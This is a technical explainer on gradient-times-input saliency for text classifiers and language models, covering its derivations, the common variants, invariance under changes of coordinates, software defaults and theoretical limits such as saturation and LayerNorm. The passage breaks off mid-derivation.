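# Gradient-times-input saliency for text models: token scores, span importance and how the variants compare

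## What a saliency score for text is meant to tell us

Gradient-times-input estimates how much each piece of a text mattered to one output of a neural network. If a network has labelled a film review positive, for example, the method gives each word or word fragment in the review a number, which software usually displays as a coloured highlight. Researchers call this number a saliency (or salience) score, and they call the wider family of techniques input attribution or feature attribution.

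The idea came from image recognition. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) recounts that Simonyan and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel affected the score of the predicted class. For text, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, credit gradient-times-input to a 2015 paper by Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas on extracting salient sentences from documents. The method is still in use, and both *Jacobian Scopes* and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) include it among the methods they evaluate on language models.

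### From text to a prediction

A neural network computes with numbers, so the text must first be converted to numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, and gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. The model's first layer then looks up each token's embedding, a row of numbers in a large table. Embeddings in large language models have from roughly 768 to 16,384 numbers. Training sets the values in the table along with the rest of the model's parameters.

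Further layers transform these vectors and mix information between them, and the last layer returns raw scores called logits. A sentiment classifier might return one logit for "positive" and one for "negative". A generative language model returns one for every entry in its vocabulary, each rating that entry as the next token. A function called softmax turns logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

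$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Logits of 2 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

A saliency score always concerns a single output number, and somebody has to choose which. With a classifier the usual choice is the logit or the probability of the predicted class. Generative models leave more room. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compared saliency scores with recordings from people listening to stories, used the raw logit of the word that actually came next in the story. Where the tokenizer split that word into several tokens, the researchers normally took the first, so the scores explained the beginning of the word. To explain a whole generated answer, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each one given the prompt $x$ and the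 part of the answer already written:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token can matter a lot to the third word of an answer but hardly at all to the answer as a whole, so one prompt has many possible saliency maps.

### One vector per token

The partial derivative of the logit with respect to one component of one token's embedding is the ratio of the change in the logit to a small change in that component, as the small change shrinks towards zero and everything else stays fixed. If it equals 3, raising the component by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. The gradient is the collection of all these derivatives.

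Nudging the components one at a time would be slow, because a review of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has 15,360 of them. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all the derivatives together. The model first computes its output (the forward pass), and backpropagation then works from the output back to the input, applying the chain rule at every layer (the backward pass). *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that for a function with *n* inputs and one output, a single backward pass yields the full gradient, while carrying derivatives forward needs *n* passes. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the model's parameters, whereas saliency keeps the parameters fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the embeddings.

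The result has the same shape as the input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a table with one row for each of the text's *n* tokens and one column for each of the *d* embedding dimensions. A row may hold 768 numbers, which is too many to read as a highlight, so each row has to be reduced to a single score, and calculus doesn't determine how to do this.

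One can score a token by taking the length of its gradient vector, averaging the gradient's components, or taking the gradient's dot product with the token's embedding, which is gradient-times-input. These methods can give very different scores. Suppose a token has the two-dimensional embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 3). The gradient's length is about 3.0 and the average of its components is 1.75, but the dot product is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 3 = −2. The token has a large score by length, but its negative dot product means it counts against the prediction.

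Even one score per token is often too fine-grained. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) note that tokens don't line up with units of meaning and that a prompt may contain thousands of them. They built a tool that reports scores for whole words, sentences or paragraphs, and they illustrate it with a developer whose prompt asks a language model to recommend dishes. The model recommends quiche as "worth trying" to a diner who cannot eat eggs. Using sentence-level scores for that recommendation, the developer finds a faulty worked example in the prompt. It correctly notes that the diner dislikes onions but still recommends onion soup, probably because of a copying error. This would have been hard to find quickly from a list of token scores. Tenney and colleagues grant that most saliency methods do not causally predict what a model will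 do, and they treat the scores as hints about where to look.

### Sensitivity and saliency

A reader might want a saliency score to measure either of two things, which Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity and saliency. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the token's embedding moved slightly. Saliency is how much the token, as it stands, contributed to the output. On their account, the plain gradient measures sensitivity and gradient-times-input measures saliency.

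A model can be sensitive to an input that contributes nothing to its output. If a model computes 5*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 4, the output is 4. The model is five times as sensitive to *a* as to *b*, but the whole output comes from *b*. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 0 for *a* and 4 for *b*, which correctly divides the output between them. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that for linear models like this one, gradient-times-input gives the same result as the other contribution methods the paper analyses.

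For a curved function, sensitivity and contribution can favor different inputs. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience paper, uses the function sin(*X*₁) + cos(*X*₂) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slope is 1 in the direction of *X*₁ and 0 in the direction of *X*₂, so a sensitivity measure gives *X*₁ the higher score. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so the whole output comes from the term containing *X*₂. The paper also notes that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output.

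Gradient-times-input returns zero for both features here because both inputs are zero. This may be reasonable if zero stands for missing information, since there was then no information to contribute, and the 1 is the function's output on an empty input. A contribution is always relative to something, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* defines it as a feature's effect measured against a baseline. This comparison is awkward for text, because a language model may not treat a vector of zeros as an absent word.

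The label "saliency" describes the purpose of gradient-times-input but doesn't guarantee that the method achieves it. The method uses the slope at one point to estimate the effect of the entire embedding. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* therefore classes it as a local, first-order technique that assumes infinitesimally small changes. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how much the model's output curves between the real embedding and zero.

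### Faithful and plausible highlights

A highlight can look right to a reader without reflecting anything the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

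Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using the system would do better at their task, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers. But the highlights would contain no information about which tokens the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that improved human performance cannot establish faithfulness. Human ratings cannot either, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them.

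The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility matters in practice to someone debugging a model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a Google Research post by Filippova and Ebert (2022), describes sentiment classifiers that rely on a numeric rating. The phrase "7 out of 10" can trigger a positive verdict even after somebody rewrites the rest of the review to be negative. If a saliency map for such a classifier highlights "charming" and "moving", it looks plausible, and the developer moves on without fixing the fault. A faithful map would highlight "7 out of 10", an odd result that would point the developer to the problem. This is why Bastings and Filippova hold that faithfulness matters more than plausibility to model developers, who are trying to find out where a model disagrees with human intuition.

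An explanation simplifies the model, so it cannot be perfectly faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. They also observe that heat maps over text assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, which they do not endorse. That assumption is doubtful for a phrase like "not good", where "not" changes the effect of "good". Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness either. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some tests can give a method a better score merely because it leaves more of the text in place.

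### The "eastwood" example

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in the research paper *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, open with a case that shows what a developer faces. They took a sentence from a standard collection of film reviews and a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that researchers commonly adapt for classifying text. They then scored the sentence's tokens in four ways:

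| Method | How it scores a token | Score for "eastwood" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 norm | Length of the gradient vector | Highest |
| Gradient-times-input | Dot product of gradient and embedding | Lowest |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged on a path from a baseline input, times the distance travelled | Mid-range |
| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model, fitted to the classifier's outputs on randomly masked copies of the text | Highest |

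The model, sentence and prediction are the same in every row. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with good or bad reviews could not tell from these rows whether it does.

Some of the spread can be explained by what the methods measure. A gradient's length is never negative, but a dot product can be, as with the toy token that had a gradient length of 3.0 and a dot product of −2. The classifier could likewise be highly sensitive to "eastwood" even though the name counts against the predicted class. This doesn't explain why gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, which are both supposed to measure contribution, score the token differently. Filippova and Ebert's later post shows the same example with LIME's score in the middle rather than at the top. LIME masks tokens at random and its results vary with settings such as the masking token, which may explain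 the change, but knowing this is little help to the developer.

Comparing the four maps can't show which of them is faithful, because nobody knows what the classifier actually used. Bastings and colleagues later planted artificial clues in training data so that they would know which words mattered. With an ordinary model, a developer can at least change the text and see how the output changes. The Learning Interpretability Tool's *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the software that produced the "eastwood" maps, does this with a negative review of an actress's performance. The gradient norm and integrated gradients both gave "actress" and "her" considerable weight, which suggested that the performer's gender was contributing to the negative verdict. LIME gave the two words small scores with the opposite sign. The tutorial then replaced them with "actor" and "his". The classifier still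 called the review negative, with about the same confidence, and the tutorial concluded that gender had not driven the verdict on that one review.

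## How token scores are computed from word embeddings

Words can't vary continuously, so it isn't obvious what a derivative with respect to a word means. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014; dated 2015 in some later papers) gives an interpretation that leads directly to gradient-times-input. A second derivation, based on the effect of setting the word's embedding to zero, gives the same formula.

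### The derivative with respect to a word

Give every word in the vocabulary a number, and describe the word at position *i* of a text by a list with one entry per vocabulary word. The entry for the word that is actually there equals 1 and all the others equal 0. Researchers call such a list a one-hot vector. If $w_v$ is the embedding of vocabulary word $v$, the model's lookup step is a weighted sum of embeddings:

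$$x_i = \sum_v o_{vi}\, w_v$$

Here $o_{vi}$ is entry $v$ of the one-hot vector, and $x_i$ is the embedding that enters the network. Only one weight is nonzero, so for word number $j$ the sum is $w_j$. But the formula is also defined for weights that no real text would produce. Raising $o_{ji}$ from 1 to 1.01 stretches the embedding by 1%, and the network can still process the stretched vector.

Backpropagation supplies $g_i$, the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to $x_i$, which Denil and colleagues call the backward message. The chain rule then carries it one step further back, from the *d* components of the embedding to the one-hot entry:

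$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_{ji}} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}}\,\frac{\partial x_{ik}}{\partial o_{ji}} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} g_{ik}\, x_{ik} = g_i \cdot x_i$$

The middle step holds because the derivative of component *k* of the embedding with respect to $o_{ji}$ is component *k* of $w_j$, and $w_j$ is $x_i$. The derivative with respect to the word is therefore the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

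Denil and colleagues applied this to film reviews with a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text. They took the absolute value of the dot product, reasoning that its size shows which words need to change least to affect the output most. That reasoning describes the output's sensitivity to a word rather than the word's contribution to the output. An earlier version of the work, *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014), multiplied gradient by embedding for whole sentences but gave no such formula for words.

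### The effect of setting the embedding to zero

For a small change $\Delta$ in one token's embedding, the output changes by about $g_i \cdot \Delta$. This is the first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the function as a straight line near the current input. Setting the embedding to zero means choosing $\Delta = -x_i$, and this gives

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \approx g_i \cdot x_i$$

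A score of 0.7 means the output would fall by an estimated 0.7 if a zero vector replaced the token's embedding. A negative score means the output would rise.

Both derivations use the slope of the output with respect to a number *c* that multiplies the embedding, where *c* = 1 gives the real text and *c* = 0 gives the zero vector. The one-hot derivation gives this slope at *c* = 1. The zeroing derivation assumes that the slope stays the same between *c* = 1 and *c* = 0, so it is exact only if the output is a straight-line function of *c*.

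If the baseline is the mask token's embedding $b_i$ instead of the zero vector, the same approximation gives a score of $g_i \cdot (x_i - b_i)$, which can change how the tokens rank.

### The variants and where they came from

All the common variants start from the same gradients:

| Score of token *i* | Formula | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | $\sum_k \lvert g_{ik} \rvert$ | No |
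| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$ | No |
| Gradient mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_{ik}$ | Yes |
| Gradient-times-input (dot product) | $\sum_k g_{ik}\,x_{ik}$ | Yes |
| Absolute dot product | $\lvert \sum_k g_{ik}\,x_{ik} \rvert$ | No |
| Integrated gradients | $\sum_k (x_{ik}-b_{ik})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} g_{ik}\!\left(b+\tfrac{s}{m}(x-b)\right)$ | Yes |

In the last row, $g_{ik}(\cdot)$ is the gradient component at the point in brackets, *b* is the baseline text, and *m* is the number of steps between the baseline and the real text.

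*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) brought plain gradients to neural text models. According to Bastings and colleagues, it reduced each gradient to its L1 norm or to the mean absolute value of its components, which gives the same ranking because it is the L1 norm divided by *d*. The paper described the result as the amount a unit contributes to the final meaning. That explanation fits the product of gradient and input better, while the other early paper explained the product as a sensitivity, which fits gradient size better.

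Bastings and colleagues cite papers from 2018 and 2019 for the L2 norm, but *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) had already used its square. Squaring preserves the ranking of tokens but exaggerates the gaps between their scores. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) points out that these squares add up to the squared length of the whole gradient, not to the class score. For a linear classifier that works on word frequencies, the squared derivative is the word's squared weight, so a word gets the same score in every document.

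Bastings and colleagues trace the gradient mean to a 2021 paper by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who cited *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). The 2020 study reduced vectors to scores both by averaging and by taking the L2 norm, and it applied each method to plain gradients and to the products $g_{ik}x_{ik}$. It labelled both product scores "InputXGrad", distinguished only by a superscript. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) calls averaging and the L2 norm the two most common ways to reduce vectors to scores.

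Averaging the products over dimensions gives the dot product divided by *d*, which ranks tokens in the same order as the dot product because *d* is the same for every token. Taking the L2 norm of the products instead removes the sign and prevents products from cancelling, so a token with products 3 and −3 has a dot product of 0 but an L2 norm of about 4.2. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) keeps the sign by summing over dimensions, which for gradient-times-input gives the dot product. Readers need to check which of these scores a paper uses when it reports results for "input times gradient".

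Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017, and Bastings and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Mudrakarta and colleagues for the zero-vector baseline on text. The path from baseline to input changes all the tokens together, so the score of "good" depends on gradients taken when the other tokens are also partway between baseline and input. The zeroing derivation, by contrast, changes only one token. With a zero baseline and a single step, the formula in the table becomes exactly gradient-times-input.

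*GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering language models, describes a related method, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. The averaged gradient can replace $g_i$ in the first five rows.

### A worked example: "not a good film"

Suppose a classifier reads "not a good film", and we want to explain its logit for the negative class. The numbers in this example are invented, and the embeddings have only two dimensions to keep the arithmetic short.

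| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Dot product | L2 norm | L1 norm | Gradient mean | L2 norm of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| a | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.6, −0.6) | 0.12 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.08 |
| good | (−0.5, 1.0) | (0.2, −0.4) | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.41 |
| film | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

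For "not", the dot product is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.70, and the L2 norm is the square root of 0.64 + 0.04, about 0.82.

The dot product scores "not" as the strongest contributor to a negative prediction and "good" as counting against it, as expected. The L1 and L2 norms rank "a" highest because it has a long gradient, even though its embedding is short. A developer who saw "a" at the top of a heat map might conclude that the classifier was broken, but the map only shows that the classifier is sensitive to changes at that position.

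Taking the absolute value of the dot product keeps "not" first and moves "good" from last place to second. This is useful for finding influential words regardless of direction, but the map no longer shows that "not" and "good" have opposite effects. The L2 norm of the products gives the same ranking here, but the cancelling products above show that the two rankings can differ.

### Changing the coordinates

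A network can store its embeddings in different coordinates and still return the same output for every text. For example, one could double the second component of every embedding and halve every weight in the next layer that multiplies it. A score that changes under such a rescaling depends partly on how the network stores its embeddings.

In general, let *A* be an invertible matrix, replace each embedding *x* by $x' = Ax$, and have the next layer undo the change. By the chain rule the new gradient is $g' = (A^{-1})^{\top} g$, so

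$$g' \cdot x' = g^{\top} A^{-1} A\, x = g \cdot x$$

An invertible linear change of coordinates never changes the dot product, but it can change the L2 norm unless it is a rotation or reflection, which preserves length. In the doubling example, the L2 norm falls from 0.82 to 0.81 for "not" and from 0.85 to 0.67 for "a", so "not" now has the highest score even though the classifier still computes the same function.

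Even a rotation can change the L1 norm and the mean. Rotating all the embeddings by 45 degrees lowers the L1 norm of "a" from 1.2 to 0.85 and raises that of "not" from 1.0 to 1.13, which reverses their order. The gradient mean of "good" changes sign, from −0.1 to 0.14. This is a serious objection to the mean, because readers may take its sign as evidence for or against the class when it depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

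The dot product has its own weakness, which is that it depends on where the origin is. Suppose we add (1, 1) to every embedding and let the next layer subtract it again. The gradients and their norms stay the same, but each dot product changes by the sum of that token's gradient components. "Film" goes from 0.06 to 0.26 and overtakes "a", which stays at 0.12. The scores change because the zero vector no longer represents the same point in the original embedding space. Integrated gradients gives the same scores under both kinds of change, provided that we transform the baseline in the same way as the embeddings.

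### Logit, probability or loss

The formulas do not specify which output *f* is. For a two-class model with one logit *f* and probability *p*, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. That factor is positive and the same for every token, so switching between the logit and the probability does not change how gradient norms or the dot product rank tokens. For integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path, so the ranking can change. This is consistent with Bastings and colleagues' finding that, on two-class tasks, the choice between logits and probabilities made a large difference only for integrated gradients.

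With more classes the choice matters for every method. The gradient of the log-probability of class *c* is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

so a token that raises all the logits equally gets a positive score when *f* is the logit of class *c*, and zero when *f* is the log-probability. Bastings and colleagues note the case for probabilities, which reflect a class's standing relative to its rivals.

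Taking the gradient of the loss instead of the prediction can reverse the signs of the token scores. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label, so a word that supports the label lowers the loss and gets a negative dot product. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) specifies that the backward pass for saliency should start from the prediction, not the loss. Denil and colleagues used the loss but first flipped the predicted label. In a two-class model that is 99% sure, the gradient of the loss for the predicted label is 0.01 times as large as the logit's gradient and has the opposite sign. With the flipped label, the factor is 0.99 and the signs match.

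Papers on language models still differ on this:

- *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions on multiple-choice questions, takes the dot product and differentiates the total log-probability of each answer option. Every token in a question with four options therefore gets four scores.
- *GBC* (2026), a paper on systems of several cooperating models, differentiates the product of the output words' probabilities, and tries both the L1 norm and the product with the input.
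- *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which looks for hidden triggers planted in a classifier, takes the L2 norm and differentiates the predicted class's logit.

For one fixed output, multiplying probabilities gives the same ranking as adding log-probabilities, but on a very different scale. Fifty probabilities of one half multiply to about $10^{-15}$, so raw scores for a long answer and a short one aren't comparable.

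### Which vector counts as the input

In BERT-style models, the first layer receives the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding for the token's place in the sequence, and a segment embedding for which of two texts it belongs to. A small change to any of the three changes the sum by the same amount, so they all have the same gradient and the same gradient norm. The dot product does depend on which embedding is used, because multiplying the gradient by the sum adds a position term and a segment term to the word's own score. If the "a" in our example had the position embedding (0.5, −0.5), including it would raise the score from 0.12 to 0.72, above the 0.70 that "not" gets from its token embedding alone.

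Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, apply gradient-times-input to the internal vectors at a chosen layer deeper in the network instead of to the word embeddings. They multiply each position's vector by the gradient of the class logit and sum over the components. They argue that explanations based on embeddings become less clear as information passes through many layers, and that the last layers hold most of the task-specific information.

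Position scores are hard to map back to words because every layer of a transformer, the type of network that includes BERT, mixes information between positions. The vector at position 3, for example, no longer represents only the third token. Hou and Castanon therefore reuse the part of the model that predicted hidden words during pre-training. For each position, it returns a probability for every word in the vocabulary. They keep the probabilities of the words that occur in the text and use them as weights to distribute the position's score among those words. Finally, they set negative totals to zero, which removes the scores of words that count against the class, like "good" in our example.

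They tested this on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with film reviews and news articles. They report that removing the words it ranked highly hurt the classifier's performance more than removing those chosen by competing methods, and that fewer words ranked as important for several classes at once. One limitation is that pre-training fitted the word guesser to the last layer's output, so using it on earlier layers relies on a conjecture that all layers share one space. Another is that the method keeps one entry per distinct word, so two occurrences of "good" in a review share a score.

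*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* also uses inner layers, here those of generative models. Its method, Grad-ELLM, starts from the next token's logit and combines gradient-based weights for the components with token weights from the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between positions.

### What software does by default

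Software defaults make these choices for many users. For example, ferret, an open-source Python library for explaining text models, differentiates the logit, multiplies gradients by inputs unless the user turns this off, and sums over the embedding dimensions. Its default score is therefore the signed dot product. It also computes scores for class 1 unless the user names another class. If class 1 is "positive" and the model classifies a review as negative, the words that led to that prediction will tend to have negative scores. A user who doesn't know about the default could mistake those words for evidence against the prediction.

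For integrated gradients, ferret builds a baseline from padding tokens, the filler used to make texts equal in length, but keeps the special tokens that open and close the text. The input and baseline are identical at those two positions, so integrated gradients always gives them a score of zero. Gradient-times-input in the same library can give them large scores because its implicit baseline is a zero vector. If the two methods disagree about the special tokens, part of the reason is how the library builds its baseline for integrated gradients.

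A tutorial for Captum, an attribution library that ferret uses, also computes integrated gradients from a padding baseline, with 500 steps, and sums over the embedding dimensions. It then divides the scores by the L2 norm of all the scores in the text. For the dot products of "not a good film" this would give 0.80, 0.14, −0.57 and 0.07. The ranking and signs stay the same, but the numbers no longer estimate changes in the logit, and a text with only small scores gets colours as strong as any other. The tutorial also prints the model's probability next to each map, although the scores are for the logit.

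### Jacobian Scopes

All the methods so far explain one number, but a language model returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and often several next words would do. *Jacobian Scopes* generalises the gradient norm to cover this case. Let *y* be the model's final internal vector, from which it computes all the logits, and let $J_t$ be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every component of *y* with respect to every component of token *t*'s embedding. Choose a direction *v* that stands for what needs explaining. The token's score is

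$$\lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

Computing the whole Jacobian would take one backward pass per component of *y*, but differentiating the single number $v \cdot y$ gives the scores of all the tokens in one pass. Of all changes of a given small length to a token's embedding, the one in the direction of $v^{\top} J_t$ moves *y* furthest along *v*. The score is an unsigned measure of sensitivity, equal to the size of that movement per unit of change in the embedding.

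The paper offers three choices of *v*:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of weights that produces the target word's logit. The score is then the L2 norm of that logit's gradient, as in the table of variants. (Replacing the norm with a dot product with $x_t$ would give gradient-times-input.)
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of *y* itself. The length of *y* scales all the logits together, so the score shows which tokens affect the model's confidence.
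- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to *y* alters the whole set of probabilities the most.

Fisher Scope needs a detour. The standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, the KL divergence, is zero when nothing has moved and can't be negative. Its slope at the real input is therefore zero, and an ordinary gradient would give every token a score of zero. The method uses the curvature instead. With *U* as the matrix that turns *y* into logits and *p* as the vector of probabilities, it computes

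$$F = U^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\right) U$$

and takes as *v* the eigenvector of *F* with the largest eigenvalue. On the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, this one direction accounts for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, yet using 256 directions improved the test results only slightly.

The paper tested the scores on six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using story passages with a final word to predict and German sentences to translate. It replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the correct word's log-probability fell. The best of the three Scopes significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, mostly by small margins. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on the story passages, Fisher Scope scored −1.32 (lower is better), Semantic Scope −1.30, "Input × Gradient" −1.28 and random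 selection −0.26. Integrated gradients did clearly better in one case, translation with Gemma-3 4B, but that advantage disappeared when padding tokens replaced the zero vectors.

Integrated gradients also did badly in an example where the model predicted the word "liberal". Semantic Scope highlighted "Columbia" in the prompt, while integrated gradients shifted much of the weight to the first tokens. The paper attributes this to the part of the path near the zero baseline, where the model receives almost no input and its attention concentrates on the earliest positions.

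Semantic Scope and the paper's "Input × Gradient" each did better in six of the twelve combinations, sometimes by only 0.01, so multiplying by the embedding brought no consistent gain. But the paper's "Input × Gradient" is the L2 norm of the products, and its experiments did not include the signed dot product.

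## What theory says about when the scores can be trusted

In some networks, the signed dot products of all the tokens add up exactly to the model's output, a property called conservation (or completeness). Where it holds, a token that scores 2 when the logit is 5 contributed two fifths of the logit. Gradient norms never have this interpretation. Whether the dot products have it depends on how the network's output changes when every number in its input is multiplied by the same factor.

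### Networks where the scores add up

Take a network that consists only of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU is the function max(0, *z*), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose also that the network has no biases, the constants that most layers add to their weighted sums. If we double the input, every weighted sum doubles, every ReLU passes on twice as much, and the output doubles. For any positive number *c*,

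$$f(cx) = c\, f(x)$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to *c* and set *c* = 1. The right side gives $f(x)$. By the chain rule, the left side gives the sum of all the gradient-times-input scores:

$$\sum_i g_i \cdot x_i = f(x)$$

In a ReLU network without biases, the scores sum exactly to the output wherever the gradient exists, but an individual score may not equal the effect of removing that input. If a network computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and the inputs are 3 and 1, the output is 2 and the scores are 3 and −1. Setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 2, so its score of 3 overstates the effect of removing it.

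Biases break the equality between the output and the sum of the scores because they don't grow with the input. For max(0, *x* − 1) at *x* = 3, the output is 2 but the score is 3. The missing −1 is the bias's own score if we treat the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Heat maps leave this score out because the extra input isn't a token.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015 for image classifiers, aims for conservation from the start. It takes the output as a total amount of "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron *j* divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its weighted sum:

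$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contributed 6 and −2 to a neuron that holds relevance 2, they receive 3 and −1.

Gradient-times-input follows the same rule in the networks above. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, credit earlier papers with the link and show it by writing the chain rule in terms of scores. For a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, each gradient is a score divided by the value it belongs to, so the chain rule becomes

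$$\frac{R(x_i)}{x_i} = \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

In a weighted sum the derivative is $w_{ij}$, so multiplying both sides of the chain rule by $x_i$ gives the LRP rule. An active ReLU has a slope of 1 and equal input and output, so it passes relevance through unchanged, and an inactive one passes none. Gradient-times-input and LRP therefore give identical scores in a ReLU network without biases. They differ when LRP uses other rules, such as the γ-rule, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as amplifying positive contributions.

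### Saturation

A network with biases can reach a ceiling. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

and suppose both inputs equal 1. We might think of them as "dreadful" and "unwatchable" in a review, where either word alone is enough for a fully negative verdict. The sum is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change to either input has no effect. Both derivatives are zero and gradient-times-input gives both words a score of zero, although the output is 1. One can build this function from a ReLU as 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂). At (1, 1) the ReLU is off, and the whole output comes from the first constant.

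Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the slopes along a path from (0, 0) to the actual input values. Both slopes are 1 during the first half of the path, where the sum is below 1, and 0 during the second half, so each averages 0.5. Each input changes by 1 along the path, so each word scores 0.5 and the scores add up to the output.

The zeros are still correct as the effect of removing either word by itself. If we delete "dreadful", the output stays at 1 because of "unwatchable", and deleting only "unwatchable" also leaves it at 1. But removing both words takes the output to 0, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from the zeros that neither word matters.

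Confident classifiers saturate in a similar way when the score explains a probability. In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit times *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.0001 when *p* is 0.9999. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) warn in *AttnLRP* that relevance can vanish at a saturated softmax. In all their LRP tests, they removed the final softmax and explained the logit instead. Removing the softmax doesn't help if the saturation happens deeper in the network.

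### LayerNorm and the vanishing total

Transformers contain two kinds of layer that break conservation even without biases. One is LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale. It takes a group of numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by roughly their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient-times-input scores before and after this step satisfy

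$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

The bracket equals ε/(ε + Var). With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, values that Achtibat and colleagues regard as typical, it is about one millionth. The loss comes entirely from dividing by the standard deviation, not from subtracting the mean. Doubling all the inputs also doubles their standard deviation, so the result hardly changes. Gradient-times-input measures how the output responds when the inputs grow in proportion, and LayerNorm removes nearly all of that response.

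What follows is an inference from the formula, not a finding of the paper. BERT sends its summed input embeddings directly into a LayerNorm, which normalises each token's vector separately. The formula then applies to every token by itself. Write $x_t$ for the summed embedding of token *t*, $y_t$ for its normalised version, and $g_t$ and $h_t$ for the gradients at those two points. Then

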